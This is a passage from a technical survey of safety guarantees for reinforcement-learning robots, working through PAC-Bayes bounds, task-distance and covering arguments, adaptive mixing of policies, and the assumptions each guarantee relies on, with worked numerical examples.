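Suppose the wheeled robot hits a hazard on 9% of 1,000 training maps, the divergence is 5 and $\delta$ is 0.01. Then, with 99% confidence, the failure rate on new maps is at most 17.3%, or 14.5% by a sharper version of the bound. If researchers instead ran one fixed policy on 1,000 fresh maps and it failed on 9% of them, the upper limit at the same confidence would be about 11%. PAC-Bayes is less precise than a fresh test of the same size, but it needs no extra maps, and training can minimise the bound directly, as Majumdar and colleagues do.

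Bounds on average cost require far more data when the budget is a small fraction of the maximum cost. The robot's cost can reach 1,000, so a budget of 25 becomes 0.025 when costs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the robot's average cost on the training maps is 20 and the other numbers stay the same, even the sharper version of the bound requires about 28,000 training maps to show that the average cost on new maps is within the budget.

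Majumdar and colleagues obtained a guaranteed collision-free rate of 87.9% for a simulated ground robot, using 1,000 training environments. For a robot arm trained on 2,000 objects, the guaranteed rate of successful grasps was 70.6%. A drone had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, based on 1,000 simulated environments, and succeeded in 18 of 20 real trials.

Those 18 successes are consistent with the drone's bound but are weak evidence for it, since the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 68% to 99%. The bound applies to real flights only if the real obstacle courses came from the same distribution as the simulated ones and the simulated flights matched the real ones.

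An upper bound on the true cost does not by itself show how loose the bound is. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) also derives a lower bound, so a reader can see how far apart the two are.

### Bounds for a shielded robot

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) combines a PAC-Bayes bound with a shield for indoor navigation by camera. One policy pursues the goal, and a backup policy trained only to stay safe takes over when a safety critic's estimate of the danger passes a threshold. The robot trains first in a simulator, then in a more realistic "Lab" stage where safety matters more. The bound covers the step from the Lab stage to unseen environments.

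The bound takes the worst moment in each environment and averages over environments. If the wheeled robot clips one hazard on a map, that run counts as unsafe, however well it drove otherwise. This is stricter than averaging cost over the steps of an episode. But a guaranteed safety rate of 90% still allows a robot to fail every time in one building out of ten.

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* reports guaranteed rates between 70% and 90%. Hsu and colleagues also tested the policy on a four-legged robot in ten real indoor spaces. That is too few to establish such a rate independently, since even ten safe runs would only support a rate of at least 74% at 95% confidence. Ten spaces can still be enough to reveal a false assumption. If the guaranteed rate were 90% and a robot was safe in only six of ten spaces, researchers should doubt that the real rooms came from the distribution the bound assumes, because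 a result that poor would have about a 1% chance under the guarantee.

Majumdar and colleagues extend their method to test environments from a different distribution, but any such extension has to limit how much the distribution shifts. If the total variation distance between two distributions of tasks is $\eta$, a policy's failure rates on them can differ by up to $\eta$. In the centre-to-edge split described earlier, the distance is about 0.49 for a single object. A shift of that size would raise the guaranteed upper bound on the failure rate from 12% to 61%.

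### How similar two tasks are

PAC-Bayes bounds of this kind apply to policies that don't learn on the new task. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a result about a method that learns on the new task and aims to keep every policy it uses there feasible.

They first define how far apart two tasks are. For tasks $z$ and $z'$ with rewards $r$ and $r'$, costs $c$ and $c'$, starting distributions $\rho$ and $\rho'$, and transition probabilities $P$ and $P'$, the distance is

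$$d(z,z') = \max\Big\{\lVert r-r'\rVert_\infty,\ \lVert c-c'\rVert_\infty,\ \mathrm{TV}(\rho,\rho'),\ \max_{s,a}\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot|s,a),P'(\cdot|s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The first two terms are the largest differences in reward and cost across all states and actions. The last term uses the largest total variation distance ($\mathrm{TV}$) between the two tasks' predictions for any state and action.

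This distance limits how much a policy's cost can change. If later steps count less by a factor of $\gamma$ each time, the cost of any policy differs between the tasks by at most $L\,d(z,z')$, where

$$L = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L$ is 190, so tasks 0.001 apart can differ in cost by up to 0.19, out of a maximum possible cost of 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L$ is 19,900, so a guarantee over long episodes requires almost identical tasks.

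The distance is more useful for systems with random variation than for precise machines. If the wheeled robot always stops in exactly 0.50 metres on one floor and 0.51 on another, the outcomes never coincide, so the distance is 1, the maximum. It would also be 1 if the robot needed 5 metres on the second floor. With some randomness in the braking, the outcomes overlap and similar floors count as similar.

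The *covering number* $C$ is the smallest number of tasks needed for a new task to be within $\varepsilon$ of one of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. If only friction varies, 100 tasks might be enough, but the number rises to a million if friction, load and motor delay vary independently and each needs 100 values. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training offers little benefit when tasks spread evenly over many dimensions.

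### Mixing towards a better policy

Training happens in a simulator, where violations do no harm:

1. Draw a large sample of tasks.
2. Pick a smaller set of tasks so that nearly all the others are within $\varepsilon$ of one in the set.
3. If the sample is too small to trust that coverage, double it and start again.
4. For each task in the set, learn a policy with nearly the best return.
5. Learn one cautious policy that is feasible on every task in the set, with a safety margin $\xi$.

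Step 5 requires that such a policy exists for the whole family. On the new task, the algorithm begins with the cautious policy and works towards a better one:

1. Choose the learned policy with the highest predicted return as the candidate.
2. Before each episode, select the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and the cautious policy otherwise. At first, $\alpha$ is 0.
3. Compare the average return and cost so far with the values predicted in training.
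4. If they differ too much, drop the candidate and choose another.
5. If they agree for long enough, raise $\alpha$.

The first increase in $\alpha$ is small enough that the mixture remains feasible even if the candidate has the highest possible cost at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a cautious policy whose margin is 1, $\alpha$ rises to at most 1/21, or 4.8%. As more episodes confirm the predictions, $\alpha$ approaches 1.

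Under this definition of feasibility, a mixture can be feasible even if one of its policies far exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget is 25, the cautious policy has an average cost of 10 and the candidate has an average cost of 100. With $\alpha = 1/6$, the mixture's average cost is 25, so it is feasible. Yet in one episode out of six, the robot runs a policy whose average cost is four times the budget. The theorem allows this because the random choice counts as part of the policy.

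### What the theorem guarantees

Under these conditions, every policy that the algorithm uses on a new task from the same distribution is feasible with probability at least

$$1 - 26\delta - 9\delta \ln C.$$

The formula adds up the probabilities of the ways the method could go wrong. Each round of sampling in training can give a misleading result with probability $3\delta$, and there are at most $6 + 3\ln C$ rounds, which gives $18\delta + 9\delta\ln C$. Another $6\delta$ covers the chance that the new task is unlike any in the set. The last $2\delta$ covers failures of the learning algorithms in training and unlucky episodes on the new task.

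Here is what the formula gives if $C$ stays at 100. In practice, $C$ grows somewhat as $\delta$ shrinks.

| $\delta$ | Guaranteed probability | Tasks in the first sample | Tasks in the last sample, if the set contains 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 212,000 | 27 million |
| 0.0007 | 95% | 108 million | 6.9 billion |

Ni and Kamgarpour give the probability as at least $1-\delta$ on conference slides, folding the constants into $\delta$. A reader who set $\delta$ to 0.01 in the algorithm and expected a 99% guarantee would have one of only 33%.

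Following the theory also makes the robot slow to adapt to the new task. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.01$, a margin of 1 and 100,000 planned episodes, the robot has to run the cautious policy for about 56,000 episodes before it first raises $\alpha$.

These numbers are poor forecasts because the proof assumes the worst at each step and adds the results. The method is probably much safer and faster than the formulas imply. The scaling is more informative than the numbers themselves. The number of training tasks grows roughly in proportion to $C/\delta^2$. The number of samples on the new task grows in proportion to $C$ and to $1/\xi^2$, so halving the safety margin requires at least four times as many samples.

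Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that, for some families of tasks, every algorithm needs this many samples, up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm can therefore avoid the dependence on $C$ and $\xi$ only for families with extra structure it can exploit.

### A test that starts safely by design

In the accompanying experiment, an agent has to reach a goal on a seven-by-seven grid while limiting its time in unsafe cells in the third and fifth columns. Tasks differ only in noise, the probability that a random move replaces the chosen one. The noise level has a mean of 0.3 and never exceeds 0.5. The best route is a shortcut between the unsafe columns when noise is low, and follows the edge of the grid when noise is high.

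Ni and Kamgarpour drew ten test tasks and compared their algorithm with three others, including Xu and Zhu's. All four explored safely, and the new algorithm lost about half as much reward during learning as the best of the other three. This is good evidence that mixing can speed up learning without breaking the constraint.

The grid experiment is weak evidence about finding a safe starting policy. Any policy that is feasible in this grid at a noise level of 0.5 is also feasible at every lower level, so Ni and Kamgarpour calculated the best policy for 0.5 and gave it to all four algorithms as their starting point. This required knowing the worst task in advance, so the experiment did not test whether a sample of tasks is enough to find a safe starting policy. Ten test tasks are also too few to rule out frequent failures.

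The grid also shows how strict the theorem's conditions are. The safety margin there is at most 0.15 on the theorem's scale, so $\varepsilon$ must be about 0.0001 or less. Covering 99% of the noise levels would take roughly 600 tasks if the stated spread of 0.03 is a standard deviation, and about three times as many if it is a variance. With $C = 600$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the guaranteed probability drops to 16%.

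A harder test would leave the worst noise level out of training, or use tasks with no single worst case. For example, if some floors are slippery and others have moving hazards, the policy that is safest on one kind of floor may not be safe on the other.

### Other guarantees during adaptation

Khattar and colleagues prove a bound on the average over a sequence of tasks. In the simplest version, the average amount by which the final policies exceed their limits is at most of the order of

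$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T} + D_*^2},$$

where $M$ is the number of learning steps on each task, $T$ is the number of tasks and $D_*$ measures how much the best policies for the tasks differ from a common starting policy. More tasks shrink the first term under the root but not the second. Unless the tasks are identical, further progress requires more learning on each one.

This average can hide a large violation on one task. The proof also requires a starting policy that gives every action some minimum probability in every state. If that minimum is 1% and driving into a hazard is always an option, the starting policy takes that option in at least ten of every 1,000 steps, on average. The minimum probability helps exploration but conflicts with a safe start.

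Xu and Zhu claim a stronger property, "anytime safety", meaning that every policy produced during adaptation satisfies the constraints. Ni and Kamgarpour read this guarantee as assuming that the new task is known, and the update formula on Xu and Zhu's slides supports that reading.

The slides also describe a trade-off between near-optimality and anytime safety, although the paper's title promises both. If training requires the starting policy to be feasible on every task, the adapted policies are feasible too, but the proof compares their return only with that of a policy that keeps an extra safety margin. If training relaxes this requirement, the proof compares their return with the true optimum, but the adapted policies may exceed the budget by a stated amount. A paper that cites this theorem should specify which setting it uses.

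The safety filter of Li and colleagues, described earlier, relies on the agent's beliefs about its task. The theorems behind it assume exact beliefs, but the practical method only approximates them, so the theorems explain the design without guaranteeing the safety of the trained system. Even exact beliefs fail on a task that the agent considered impossible, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. For example, a robot whose prior rules out wet floors will never infer that a floor is wet, however much it slides.

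The practical method also discounts safety, so its safety value is the probability that the robot stays safe until a random stopping time. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of a violation. With a discount of 0.99, the safety value is about 91%, but the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is only 37%. A high threshold on the discounted value can therefore still allow a high chance of violation over a long task.

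### From a simple model to a full one

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) studies policies trained on a simplified model of a cascade system. In such a system, an inner part affects an outer part but not the reverse. For example, a quadrotor's tilt determines how it accelerates, but its position doesn't affect how it tilts. In the simplified model, the quadrotor can take any tilt instantly. In the full model, a separate controller moves the quadrotor toward the tilt that the policy outputs.

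If the policy leaves the safe region with probability at most $\delta$ in the simple model, the full system stays safe for the whole episode with probability at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{\kappa\,(e_0 + \beta D)}{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial error in tilt and $D$ is the total change in the requested tilt over the episode. A fraction $\alpha$ of the error remains after each step, and each unit of change in the request adds an error of $\beta$. The constant $\kappa$ limits how much an error in tilt can alter the probabilities of the next position and velocity.

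With invented values of $\delta = 0.025$, $\kappa = 0.5$, $e_0 = 0$ and $\beta D = 0.02$, a controller with $\alpha = 0.5$ has a guarantee of 95.5%, while a slower one with $\alpha = 0.95$ has a guarantee of 77.5%. The guarantee is useful to designers because it links safety to the controller's speed, which they can measure and improve.

Rabiei and colleagues trained a policy to fly to a point on the edge of the safe region, so that any sideways overshoot counted as a violation. They varied the tilt controller and ran 100 starts with each setting. Violations occurred only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also had the largest tilt errors. This supports the theorem's qualitative prediction, but they didn't calculate the bound for any controller, so it can't be compared with the measured failures.

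The experiment also departs from the theorem's conditions in two ways. The quadrotor's equations contain no noise, so two different tilts always lead to different velocities. The total variation distance between the outcomes is therefore 1 however similar the tilts are, and no finite $\kappa$ exists. The theorem also requires the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode to be at most 0.025, but the training code applies that limit to the discounted number divided by the episode's length. In an episode of 200 steps, this allows an average of at least five unsafe steps. The policy may still be very safe, as the tests with good controllers suggest, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

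### Checking the assumptions

Each of these guarantees depends on one assumption that an experiment can test and another that is likely to fail when the new task is outside the training range.

| Guarantee | What an experiment can check | What fails under extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes bounds | Simulated costs match those on the real robot | New environments come from the training distribution |
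| Ni and Kamgarpour | The cautious policy is feasible on a fresh sample of tasks | The new task is close to one in the training set |
| Khattar and colleagues | The best policies for past tasks are similar | Later tasks are as similar as earlier ones |
| Xu and Zhu | Estimated advantages match the results of trial runs | The starting policy is feasible on the new task |
| Li and colleagues | Actions rated 95% safe turn out safe about 95% of the time | The prior gives the new task some probability |
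| Rabiei and colleagues | The tilt error shrinks at the assumed rate | The same tilt and thrust produce the same motion, even with a heavier load or in wind |

A policy that passes a check on familiar tasks may still fail on unseen ones. For example, a cautious policy that satisfies its safety constraints on every dry floor may fail on a wet one.

Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm gives some warning when a new task is outside the family. It drops any candidate whose results don't match the predictions, and if it drops them all, the task is probably outside the family. But with the settings used above for the 56,000 episodes, the algorithm needs at least 3,500 episodes to detect a difference of 1 between predicted and actual cost, and the robot would run those episodes without the guarantee.
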